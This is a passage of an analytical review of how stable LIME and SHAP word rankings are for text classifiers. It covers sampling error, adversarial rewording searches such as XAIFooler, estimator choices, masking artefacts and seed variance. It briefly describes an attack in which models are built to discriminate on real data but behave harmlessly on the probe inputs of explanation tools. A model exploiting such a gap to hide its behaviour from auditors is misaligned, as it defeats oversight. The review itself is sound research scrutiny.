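A σ of 0.1 is fairly optimistic. For a model that outputs 1 only if two particular words are both present, σ is 0.25 under the same assumptions, and the standard error is 0.007. The package also returns the R² of the surrogate model, the share of the variation in the outputs that the regression accounts for. A low R² indicates that the residuals are large relative to the effects LIME estimates.

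The number of words does not appear in the formula, so as long as there are many more samples than words, a score in a long text is about as precise as a score in a short one with the same σ. But scores are usually smaller in a long text, because more words share the total effect. If the words together change the probability by 1, the average score is 0.09 in an 11-word text and 0.004 in a 230-word text, where it is about the size of the standard error.

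The table assumes that the scores are evenly spaced from zero to twice the average and that their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard error of 0.003.

| Number of distinct words | Average score | Gap between neighbouring ranks | Chance that one run puts two neighbours in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.018 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| 230 | 0.004 | 0.00004 | Almost 1 in 2 |

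In the longer text, the order of two words ranked next to each other is almost random. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so ordering such words reliably in this example would take hundreds of millions of model calls.

The even spacing is the least realistic assumption. Many reviews have a few words with a strong effect and many with almost none. If five words have scores of 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04 and the other 225 share the rest of the effect, the top five keep their order in almost every run, while the order of the others is mostly noise. A longer text makes the ranking unstable to the extent that it spreads the effect over more words.

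Mardaoui and Garreau's mathematical guarantee looks much more pessimistic. They prove that LIME's scores settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows, and they derive a sample size large enough to bring the scores within a chosen distance of those values. This sample size grows with the ninth power of L, the number of distinct words, so doubling L multiplies it by 512. At the default kernel width it also contains the factor e¹⁶⁰, which makes it far larger than any computer could run.

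They acknowledge that the guarantee is weak for long texts and narrow kernels. The guarantee gives a sufficient number of samples, but far fewer may be enough. When they ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 samples on reviews with 35 and 29 distinct words, the scores matched the theoretical values well. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that LIME is unstable on long texts, though it offers no useful assurance that LIME is stable on them.

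### What happens when the number of samples changes

Burger and colleagues tested LIME in 2023 on three datasets with texts of different lengths. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on each dataset, then used LIME to explain a selection of texts, with between 1,000 and 7,000 samples per explanation. They compared each explanation with the one produced using the default of 5,000 samples.

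| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity to the default explanation | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| Gender-bias texts | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |

Burger and colleagues conclude that the instability is greater for longer documents, which they attribute to long texts needing more samples. The film reviews do have the lowest similarity, but mean similarity does not fall steadily with length. The symptom descriptions score slightly higher than the gender-bias texts, which are less than half as long. The datasets also differ in their number of labels, with 21 for the symptom descriptions and two for each of the others. If the similarity measure is the rank-biased overlap that the study uses later, it also concentrates on a different number of top words in each dataset. Three datasets,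 only one of which has long texts, are too few to separate the effect of length from these other differences.

Part of the dissimilarity comes from the explanations computed with few samples. By the square-root rule, scores from 1,000 samples have 2.2 times the error of scores from 5,000, and scores from 500 have 3.2 times the error. Burger and colleagues found that the variation levelled off as the number of samples grew, and that on film reviews small changes in the number mattered most below 4,000. They criticise a 2021 study by Sinha and colleagues for using only 500 samples, which in their view made LIME look much less stable than it is.

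They do not determine what causes the instability. The combination of random sampling and residuals described above is enough to explain the general pattern, including the levelling-off, but their software may also contribute. They used TextExplainer, the LIME implementation in the Python library ELI5, instead of the original package. TextExplainer also defaults to 5,000 samples, but ELI5's source code uses other sampling routines and imports a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent, which usually processes the data in random order. The percentages may therefore differ for the original package, which uses ridge regression.

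### What happens when the wording changes

The same study also measured input stability. Burger and colleagues wrote a search algorithm, XAIFooler, that rewords a text to change LIME's ranking as much as possible. It produced the first section's example of the patient with joint pain.

XAIFooler does not change common function words or the k highest-ranked words. It goes through the remaining words in order of how much deleting each one changes the prediction, starting with the largest change. For each word, it tries replacements with the same part of speech and a similar meaning, according to a numerical representation of word meanings. It keeps a replacement if the new explanation is less similar to the original explanation than any found so far, measured by rank-biased overlap. The predicted label must also stay the same, and a sentence-comparison model must rate the new text as close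 in meaning to the original.

The number of replacements is also limited, but the study gives two different limits. The main text gives 10% of the words, or three words if that is more, and the appendix gives 20%. In an 11-word text, the three-word minimum allows more than a quarter of the words to be replaced.

Burger and colleagues set k to 5 for film reviews, 3 for symptom descriptions and 2 for gender-bias texts. They compared the reworded texts with two controls. One was the unchanged text, explained again to show LIME's own variation. The other was a text in which both the words to replace and their replacements were chosen at random. The table gives the share of the top k words that stayed in the top k, averaged over the three classifiers.

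| Dataset | k | Unchanged text | Random replacements | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Gender-bias texts | 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

On film reviews, about four of the top five words stayed in place when LIME explained the same text again. That is far more than the calculation with evenly spaced scores would suggest, so the reviews probably contain a few words with much larger scores than the rest. Rewording the reviews with XAIFooler reduced the number to between three and four. This is a total loss of 27 percentage points, but 17 of those are also lost when LIME explains the unchanged text again.

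The rows are hard to compare because k differs. Losing one word changes half of a top-two list but only 20% of a top-five list. Two random rankings of 11 words would also share 18% of their top two on average, while two random rankings of 230 words would share only 2% of their top five. In addition, the search could replace a larger share of each gender-bias text. The larger effect of rewording on those texts is therefore not evidence that LIME is less stable on short texts.

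For long texts, the result with random replacements is more reassuring than the study's conclusion that LIME is "vulnerable against text perturbations". Randomly rewording film reviews caused a drop of only 2 percentage points beyond LIME's own variation. Ordinary differences in wording are therefore less of a concern than deliberate manipulation.

Burger and colleagues also tried a search guided by the "centre of mass" of the scores, which measures where in the ranking most of the weight lies. On film reviews, 86% of the top five words remained after this search, compared with 83% for unchanged text. Rewording should not make a ranking more repeatable than leaving the text alone, so differences of 3 or 4 points in these figures may be noise or a side effect of how the researchers measured the baseline.

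In the study, XAIFooler increased the movement of the top words through the ranking by 128% compared with the unchanged text and reduced the share that stayed in the top k by 15% (both are relative changes). The 128% increase is less dramatic than it looks, because the baseline is low on short texts and words can fall much further in long ones. On gender-bias texts, a version of the search guided by the distance between the scores displaced as many of the top words as XAIFooler or slightly more.

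### How far such tests misstate stability

An explanation may be unstable even when a search finds no damaging change, because a better search might find one. In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) compared XAIFooler with a genetic algorithm. XAIFooler is a greedy search, which makes the best available replacement at each step and never revises earlier ones. The genetic algorithm keeps ten reworded versions of a text, combines parts of them, and changes further words over up to ten generations.

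The experiments used the same nine similarity measures and four thresholds as the 2024 study described in the previous section. On symptom descriptions, with rank-biased overlap concentrated on the top words and a threshold of 50%, the genetic search succeeded for 50% of the texts and the greedy search for 22%. With the Jaccard index weighted by LIME's scores, the rates were 30% and 4%. The genetic search also needed fewer replacements in some cases. Under the weighted Jaccard index, its smallest successful attack changed three words, while the greedy search's changed six.

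The greedy search can therefore miss more than half of the texts for which a damaging rewording exists, which makes LIME look more stable than it is. On gender-bias texts, however, several measures showed little difference between the two searches or a slightly higher success rate for the greedy one. The experiment used only 20 texts from each dataset, and some of the reported success rates, such as 0.24 and 0.47, are impossible with exactly 20 texts, so the two searches may not have covered the same set. Burger and Walter left out texts of 100 words or more because of the computing time, so the size of the error on long texts is unknown.

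These tests also make LIME look less stable than it is. Both searches try many replacements and keep those with the lowest similarity, but each similarity includes some of LIME's own random variation. ELI5 sets no random seed by default, and Burger and colleagues report using the default settings apart from the number of samples. If they set no seed elsewhere, the search partly selects runs whose similarity is low by chance. The lowest of 20 normally distributed values is on average 1.9 standard deviations below their mean, even if all 20 come from the same unchanged text. A fair control would run LIME on the unchanged text as many times as the search does and keep the lowest similarity. Rerunning LIME on the final reworded text several times would also show how much of the drop in similarity persists.

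The constraints on meaning are also loose. In one example from Burger and Walter, a patient describes a rash on the "back, elbows, and knees", and the greedy search changes "knees" to "hips". The genetic search reaches the same threshold by changing "covered" to "encompassed", which preserves the meaning. Another greedy attack changes "sweating a lot" to "sweating a batches". Burger and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of their own reworded texts, which is higher for less predictable text. On film reviews, perplexity roughly doubled. A change in ranking after such an edit is weaker evidence against LIME than a change after a natural paraphrase.

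Some replacements also change the list of features that LIME ranks. Burger and colleagues describe an attack on a tweet that contained both "thinking" and "think". The attack changed "think" to "thinking", and "thinking" rose from fifth to first place. They present this as a manipulation that hides more relevant words. But LIME by default deletes all occurrences of a word together, so after the change the score for "thinking" covered two positions in the tweet instead of one. One would therefore expect LIME to give "thinking" a higher score even if the classifier treats both versions of the tweet the same way.

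In other cases, the classifier itself probably reacts differently to the new text. Burger and Walter give the example of a short message about a dog that fetches tennis balls. After the search changed "play tennis" to "toy tennis", the score of "tennis" rose from 0.04 to 3.04 and the word moved from seventh to first place. The scores of the other remaining words changed by less than 0.2. Random variation between runs would be unlikely to change one word's score so much and the others so little. Explaining both versions many times would show whether the jump is repeatable, and deleting "tennis" from each would help show whether the classifier had begun to rely on it.

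## How SHAP ranks words and why its rankings vary

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), scores each word by its Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley proposed this value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. SHAP treats the words as players and divides the model's output among them. Unlike a LIME score, a Shapley value does not depend on a choice of kernel width. Calculating the values exactly would take far too many model runs, so the software estimates them from a small random selection of runs, which is why reruns give different results.

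### The formula and a three-word example

Let v(S) be the model's output when only the words in the set S are present, and let L be the number of words. The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (L − |S| − 1)! / L! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other words. The second bracket is the change in the output when word i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i, so the formula averages the change over all orders of adding the words.

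Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these invented probabilities of "negative" for the phrase "not very good" and its parts.

| Words present | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| not | 0.60 |
| very | 0.50 |
| good | 0.10 |
| not very | 0.60 |
| not good | 0.80 |
| very good | 0.04 |
| not very good | 0.80 |

Three words have six orders. Each row below shows how much each word changes the probability when it joins the words before it.

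| Order of adding | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| not, good, very | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| very, not, good | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| very, good, not | 0.76 | 0 | −0.46 |
| good, not, very | 0.70 | 0 | −0.40 |
| good, very, not | 0.76 | −0.06 | −0.40 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.42** | **−0.01** | **−0.11** |

Adding "good" raises the probability of "negative" if "not" is already present and lowers it otherwise. The Shapley value of "good" averages these effects and is negative, so a display would colour the word as evidence against the label. Yet deleting "good" from the full phrase lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.60, so its occlusion score has the opposite sign. Both scores are correct, but occlusion measures only the word's effect in the full phrase.

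The three values add up to 0.30, the difference between the scores for the full phrase (0.80) and no words at all (0.50). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They show that only Shapley values combine it with two others: an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This uniqueness holds for a given v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, for one of the estimators below, that the result is only as good as the rule for replacing missing words. Yang and colleagues, for example, replace them with BERT's padding token.

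The example needed eight model runs because each of the three words can be present or absent. A text of L tokens needs 2^L runs, or about a million for 20 tokens and 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for 200. Captum, the software library that Yang and colleagues used, has an exact version that goes through every order of the features instead of every combination, which takes even longer. Captum's documentation page, *Shapley Value Sampling*, recommends the exact version only for very small inputs, such as those with fewer than seven features.

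### Three estimators

Permutation sampling draws some orders at random and averages over them. Captum's version starts with every word masked, adds the words one at a time and records each change in the output. It does this for 25 random orders by default. Each order takes about L model runs for a text of L tokens, so 25 orders take about 25L runs, or 5,000 for a text of 200 tokens.

A word's score from m random orders has a standard error of s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the word's contributions across orders. For "good" in the example, s is 0.31, so 25 orders give a standard error of 0.06, and the score is positive in about 5% of runs. The standard error for "very" is only 0.004, because the word rarely changes the output. A word that never affects the model's output always scores exactly zero.

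KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, fits a linear surrogate model, as LIME does. It looks for the scores that minimise

Σ π(S) · ( v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ )²

where the outer sum covers the sets S, the inner sum covers the words in S, and the weight is

π(S) = (L − 1) / [ (L choose |S|) · |S| · (L − |S|) ]

This weight, the Shapley kernel, is infinite for the empty text and the full text. The software therefore requires φ₀ to equal the output for the empty text and the scores to add up to the total effect. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all combinations with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values. In the example, the other six combinations have equal weights, and the regression again gives 0.42, −0.01 and −0.11.

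For longer texts, KernelSHAP uses a random selection of masked samples. According to Captum's *KernelShap*, the software first draws the number of tokens to keep, with very few or nearly all being much more likely, and then picks that many at random. In a text of 200 tokens, about half of the samples keep at most ten tokens or mask at most ten.

The Partition explainer does not use random sampling. According to SHAP's documentation, it arranges the tokens in a tree of nested groups. It divides the total effect between the two largest groups, then divides each group's share between its parts until it reaches single tokens. On a balanced tree, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of tokens, according to SHAP's *Exact explainer*. For 200 tokens, that means tens of thousands of runs instead of 10⁶⁰.

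The drawback is that the scores depend on the tree. A tree that groups "very good" allows only the four orders in which those two words are next to each other, which gives "not" a score of 0.43 and "good" a score of −0.115. A tree that groups "not very" gives them 0.415 and −0.10. The SHAP documentation calls such scores Owen values, but a contributor on GitHub argues that they are Winter values because the tree nests groups inside groups. For text models, the SHAP software normally computes the tree from the tokens.

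### Why KernelSHAP struggles with long texts

A text of L tokens has L unknown scores. The condition on their sum determines one of them, so the regression needs at least L − 1 suitable samples, or two for "Not very good". If the only sample is "not", the regression gives that word a score of 0.10, and any scores for "very" and "good" that add up to 0.20 fit equally well. Adding the sample "good" makes the solution unique but very inaccurate. "Good" now scores −0.40, so "very", the least important word, must score 0.60 to satisfy the condition on the sum, and it ranks first.

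With 25 samples of a 200-token review, infinitely many sets of scores fit the data, just as they do with one sample of the phrase. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) gives the solution in terms of the inverse of an L × L matrix built from the samples. This matrix has no inverse when there are fewer samples than tokens.

With more samples, KernelSHAP has a unique solution, but its estimates still vary between runs. Covert and Lee ran it 250 times on one prediction from census data and found that nearly all of its error came from this variation, with almost no bias. They proved that the error of a modified version follows the same square-root rule as LIME's, and the original appeared to follow it too.

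A simplified calculation like the one for LIME gives KernelSHAP scores a standard error of roughly

σ √( 2H / (n − L) ), with H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(L − 1)

σ is the standard deviation of the residuals, and n is the number of samples. The error grows very large as n approaches L from above. The table uses σ = 0.1 and assumes that the tokens together change the output by 1.

| Samples | Error, 20 tokens (average score 0.05) | Error, 200 tokens (average score 0.005) |
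|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.12 | no unique solution |
| 250 | 0.018 | 0.048 |
| 2,000 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 8,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With thousands of samples, the error in the SHAP scores is only slightly larger for the long text. As with LIME, the ranking is less reliable mainly because the scores are smaller.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives how fast the number of samples should grow with the number of tokens, L, for the simple square-root behaviour to dominate the error. For KernelSHAP, growth in proportion to L log⁴ L is sufficient, which means about 98 times as many samples for 200 tokens as for 20. Fewer may be enough, and the result contains unspecified constants, so it doesn't give a number of samples for any particular text.

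Yang and colleagues offer another explanation for the instability. A short phrase can decide a text's label, so the samples must include its words together, and Yang and colleagues argue that any given phrase becomes much less likely to be sampled as texts get longer. KernelSHAP's sampling rule doesn't quite support this, because two given tokens are both present in 36% of samples from a 20-token text and 41% of samples from a 200-token text.

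Samples that separate "not" from "good" are rarer in the longer text. "Good" appears without "not" in 14% of samples from the shorter text and 9% from the longer one. If KernelSHAP draws 25 samples of the longer text, only about two include "good" without "not", and those two also differ in many other tokens. The linear surrogate model also has no term for the joint effect of the two words, so part of that effect ends up in the residuals and adds to the noise. Permutation sampling avoids the shortage of samples that separate the words because every order adds one of them before the other.

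### The experiments of Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues measured how stable both random estimators were across reruns on BERT classifiers, using five random seeds per text. They tested 500 restaurant reviews from Yelp and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The experiments took more than 2,000 hours on one A100 GPU.

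| Estimator | Yelp: rho | Yelp: shared top-5 words | Yelp: mean squared error | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rho | MNLI: shared top-5 words | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 3 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.03 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20 |
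| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.01 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.01 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128 |

With 25 samples, KernelSHAP's ranking of a Yelp review was close to random. Two random rankings of a 58-token text would also have an average of 0.43 words in common among their top five. Captum's KernelSHAP code uses 25 samples by default, although the description on the same page gives 50. Yang and colleagues regard a rho of 0.40 as acceptable, but on Yelp even 2,000 samples fell just short of it.

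Which estimator is more stable depends on the measure. Permutation sampling had a clearly higher rho on Yelp, but two runs of KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples shared more of their top five words on both datasets. This is probably because the two methods' errors fall on different words. Permutation sampling gives words without influence almost the same near-zero scores on every run, and its errors are largest for words whose effect depends on the rest of the text. KernelSHAP spreads its errors over all words, including those the model ignores. The ignored words therefore change order between runs, which lowers rho but not the top-five overlap.

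The running times are also a misleading measure of computation. For any text shorter than 320 tokens, permutation sampling with 25 orders takes fewer model runs than KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples, and for a 40-token sentence pair it takes only about 1,000. Permutation sampling was still slower, probably because it ran the model sequentially, while KernelSHAP could run it in batches. Lundberg and Lee had claimed that KernelSHAP needs fewer model runs than permutation sampling for similar accuracy. On these texts, that advantage was at best much smaller than they suggested, and when measured by rho on Yelp, permutation sampling had the advantage.

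KernelSHAP and permutation sampling seem to approach the same scores, with most of their disagreement due to noise. If two estimators measure the same values with independent errors, the correlation between them should be about the square root of the product of their rerun correlations. For KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples and permutation sampling on Yelp, that is √(0.63 × 0.84), or 0.73, close to the 0.70 that Yang and colleagues measured in a separate comparison.

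The noise also makes the attributions less faithful. Yang and colleagues masked the 1% to 20% of tokens that KernelSHAP ranked highest. The classifiers' accuracy fell less when KernelSHAP had used 200 samples than when it had used 2,000 or 8,000.

### Length and the misleading squared error

In the plots by Yang and colleagues, rho is already markedly lower at 20 tokens and generally keeps falling as texts get longer. Rho alone is weak evidence that stability falls with length, but in the table, KernelSHAP was less stable on Yelp reviews than on the shorter MNLI pairs at every sample size, by both rho and top-five overlap. Permutation sampling had a higher rho on Yelp and almost the same top-five overlap on both datasets. It runs the model more times on longer texts, whereas KernelSHAP's number of runs stays fixed unless the user raises it. The two datasets involve different tasks, so length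 may not be the only cause.

The mean squared error on Yelp rises from 0.00 at 25 samples to 0.82 at 200, then falls to 0.01 at 8,000, while rho rises throughout. This is likely because of how regression software handles too few samples. When many solutions fit, standard routines return the one with the smallest scores, so two runs both give nearly every token a score close to zero. The squared differences are then tiny, even though the two token rankings are almost unrelated. With about as many samples as tokens, the solution is unique or nearly so, but individual scores can become very large, like the 0.60 for "very". Many Yelp reviews are long enough that 200 samples is close to their number of tokens.

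Yang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.41 between error and rho on Yelp. They call it not significant but print p < 0.05, which would make it significant. The table's five rows give the same correlation, and with only five points p is about 0.5. The pattern in the table is better evidence than the correlation.

### SHAP on large language models

Comparable rerun measurements on large language models are hard to find. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on such models, repeats the BERT results. The compute needed for each model run also encourages researchers to use fewer runs. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) applies permutation sampling to four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using only four orders per prediction. It reports that this cut model calls fivefold and kept the attributions faithful. But it explains predictions from financial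 tables, so it is weak evidence that four orders are enough for long texts. If the orders are independent, using four gives 2.5 times the sampling error of using 25.

Generated text adds further variation because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) scores each part of a prompt by how much it contributes to the similarity between the model's answer and its answer to the full prompt. These scores can vary even when all 2^L combinations of parts are used. The Shapley formula uses the output for the same combination several times, sometimes adding it and sometimes subtracting it. If the model generates a new answer each time, these terms no longer cancel, and the scores need not add up to the total effect.

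Naudot and colleagues make the scores add up again by storing the answer to each combination and reusing it. This keeps the scores consistent within a run, but a new run without the stored answers can still produce a different ranking. They also state that a part without influence still scores zero when answers are random. However, their proof requires the outputs with and without that part to be identical in every combination, which will rarely happen with random answers.

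### Deterministic results can also mislead

The Partition explainer gives the same ranking every time, but with a limited number of model runs it may stop before it reaches single tokens. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* documentation, it then leaves credit on groups, which suits text because neighbouring words can share it. For "not very good", a tree that groups "very good" gives that pair −0.13, so "very" scores −0.065 if the words share the credit equally. A tree that groups "not very" gives that pair 0.40, so "very" scores 0.20 under the same split and outranks "good". Both results are repeatable, but neither matches the Shapley value of "very", which is −0.01.

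A small edit can have the same effect as choosing another tree. An extra word at the start of a text may move the boundaries between groups, so that "very" shares credit with "not" instead of "good". The ranking then changes even if the model's output for the phrase stays the same. Raising the limit on model runs shows whether this is the cause, because the explainer can then divide the credit down to single tokens.

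Other deterministic methods also have errors. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to predict Shapley values directly. It always returns the same scores for a given text, but on MNLI its rankings had a correlation of only 0.42 with those from permutation sampling.

Even exact Shapley values can describe a model poorly. *SPEX* (2025), which proposes a method for scoring combinations of words as well as single words, compared several kinds of attribution for large language models. SHAP became less faithful as the number of inputs grew, and LIME did better. According to the study, this is unsurprising because Shapley values must add up to the output for the full text but need not predict the outputs for masked versions of it. Exact values can also change when someone rewords the text, since v then describes the model's response to different words. "Not very good" and "not particularly good"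 have the same Shapley values only if the classifier gives matching probabilities for all eight combinations.

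## Causes of variation other than sampling

With unlimited masked samples, LIME and SHAP would each give the same ranking for a text on every run. That ranking would still depend on what the method substitutes for a masked word and on the random seed used to train the model, and another attribution method might still give a different ranking.

### Texts unlike the training data

Masked samples such as "The soup cold and waiter, but cake excellent" rarely resemble anything in the training data, so training does not determine how the model should treat them.

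*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a word's score depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. Someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then scores a word by subtracting the output for BERT's mask token from the output for the word. The mask token never occurred in the classifier's training data, so those weights and settings largely determine its output. Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained with different seeds, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90. "Superb" then scores 0.45 in one copy and 0.05 in the other, even if the copies agree on every real word.

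Each score is still correct for its own copy of the model, because replacing the word did change that copy's output. Hase and colleagues accept this, but they object that people expect an attribution to show what the model learned from its data, and this one mostly shows something else. When they added heavily masked versions of the texts to the training data, the models became much more robust to masking and lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average. This result supports their diagnosis, but the method requires retraining, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

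Masked texts that are unfamiliar to the model can make rankings vary when the mask or the model changes, but they don't by themselves make reruns differ. Deleting a word, replacing it with LIME's placeholder and replacing it with BERT's padding token give the model different texts, so the three methods can produce different rankings.

Because the attributions depend on unfamiliar inputs, a model's developer can also make them misleading on purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave harmlessly on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The attributions then show no discrimination, no matter how many samples the user draws.

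In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in long medical texts. They trained ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT, on 467 discharge summaries of hospital patients with kidney stones. The model used the summaries, cut at 1,024 tokens, to predict whether a patient had stayed longer than the median.

One test used 500 masked versions of an invented note about a woman with diabetes and chest pain. The model gave 86 of them (17%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One version that scored 0.778 consisted of fragments such as "with type diabetes" and "for nitroglycerin". Miok and colleagues regard this as a fundamental flaw of perturbation methods.

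The test is weaker than it looks because the paper does not report the score of the complete note. If that score was 0.95, most masked versions scored much lower, but if it was 0.76, masking often made little difference. The fragments still mention diabetes, chronic disease and pain, which could be good reasons to expect a long stay. The complete note was also unlike the training data. It had fewer than 40 words and did not mention kidney stones, while the real summaries were hundreds of tokens long or more.

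Miok and colleagues' test on real summaries is more informative. For 20 summaries, they deleted LIME's ten highest-ranked words one after another. The first one or two deletions usually cut the model's confidence sharply, and those after the fourth changed it little. This is consistent with a few words having large scores and the rest having scores near zero. But the deletions were cumulative, so if deleting the first four words had already undone the prediction, deleting the fifth would change little, even if that word mattered in the full text.

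Underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your" often appeared in LIME's top ten features. Miok and colleagues attribute this to the frequency or placement of these items rather than their meaning. The model may still have used some of them. In the hospital database the study used, underscores stand for names and dates removed for privacy, and the summary of a longer stay may contain more of them. If the model did use them, the attribution would be faithful but implausible, and filtering out the symbols, as the study did for a second chart, would hide what the model relied on.

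The paper also lists instability between runs among LIME's faults, and claims that the test with the invented note shows it indirectly. It does not measure this instability, since none of its tests compares two LIME runs on the same text.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

When "and" ranks high, the cause may be the model or the attribution method. To study this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT on generated 20-token texts with random labels. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and a third contained different punctuation marks in random order. They trained each model ten times on each dataset and recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first. Since neither words nor positions were related to the labels, an unbiased method should rank each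 kind of token and each position first equally often.

Kamp and colleagues measured bias as the Jensen–Shannon distance between the observed distribution P of top-ranked tokens and an even distribution Q:

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ), with M = (P + Q)/2

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A method that always ranked the first of the 20 tokens highest would have a position bias of 0.92. The table gives averages over the six methods.

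| Texts | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Word bias, BERT | Word bias, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The newer model had less position bias on two datasets but more word bias on all three, so it was not less biased overall. The largest position bias, 0.66, came from the simplest method, which uses only the gradient at the text itself. It strongly favoured the start of the text on ModernBERT with the texts of full stops and commas. LIME's position bias in the same setting was 0.07.

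Kamp and colleagues expect the most extreme position biases to come from the attribution methods themselves. This is plausible for the simple gradient, but a model trained on random labels may still produce output that depends on position, even though it cannot learn a useful rule. LIME ignores position when choosing which words to mask, so its position bias of 0.15 to 0.24 on BERT more likely comes from the model.

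The experiment shows where a method assigns credit when there is no good reason to assign it anywhere. Many words in a long document similarly give little reason for credit, so the method's biases could affect the lower ranks even when the top few words are right. These biases could also make the lower ranks look reproducible, because a fixed bias toward the start of the text recurs on every run.

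In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues used English sentences about topics such as climate change and traffic. In each text, either all three sentences stated a cause or none did, and the classifiers had to tell the two kinds of text apart. The researchers presented each text in all six sentence orders, so each sentence came first, second and third twice. If a model relies mainly on the same sentence in every order, the top-ranked word should fall equally often in each of the three positions.

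Both models solved this task almost perfectly. On BERT, the top-ranked word was in the last sentence somewhat too often, especially in texts without causal statements. On ModernBERT, the bias was only 0.01 to 0.03 for those texts, and for texts with causal statements it ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with SHAP's Partition explainer. The texts averaged only 64 words, so these results are weak evidence about position bias in long documents.

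### Equally accurate models with different attributions

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained 200 copies of CamemBERT, differing only in random seed, to separate news from opinion in French-language Belgian press articles. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, the same deterministic method that Loncour and colleagues later used.

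For two news texts of about 50 tokens, the correlations between different copies' attributions were only 0.15 and 0.39. Among the 100 most accurate copies, whose accuracies did not differ significantly, they were 0.15 and 0.42. Three copies classified another news text correctly, but the attributions of two mainly highlighted punctuation and conjunctions, while those of the third highlighted the French words for "parties", "government" and "European Union".

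Choosing models with more similar accuracy therefore did little to make their attributions agree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for image classifiers, where the permitted difference in performance between models had little effect on how much their attributions overlapped. Attributions can vary more when the models are of different types. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), which did not test language models, SHAP rankings had an average rho of 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one.

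Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the number of adjectives and question marks. It reached the same solution every time, so its attributions never changed. It was less accurate than CamemBERT, at 88.9% compared with 93% to 97%.

Loncour and colleagues continued this work. For each text, they correlated each copy's attribution φᵢ with the mean attribution of the other copies and averaged the results over all m copies:

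MCWME = (1/m) Σ r(φᵢ, φ̄₋ᵢ)

MCWME stands for "mean correlation with mean explanation". Its values are higher than the correlation between two individual copies, because averaging removes much of the variation. If every pair among 100 copies has the same correlation, an MCWME of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between any two. The earlier study's correlations of 0.15 and 0.39 would be MCWME values of about 0.38 and 0.62.

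The simplest dataset contained 10,000 ten-word sentences, each with either "John" or "James". The 100 copies selected for comparison classified them perfectly, and their attributions were almost identical, giving nearly all the credit to the name. When the researchers shuffled the words in each sentence and trained new copies, the attributions were slightly less stable. The difference was significant for all but one of the 80 sentences they tested.

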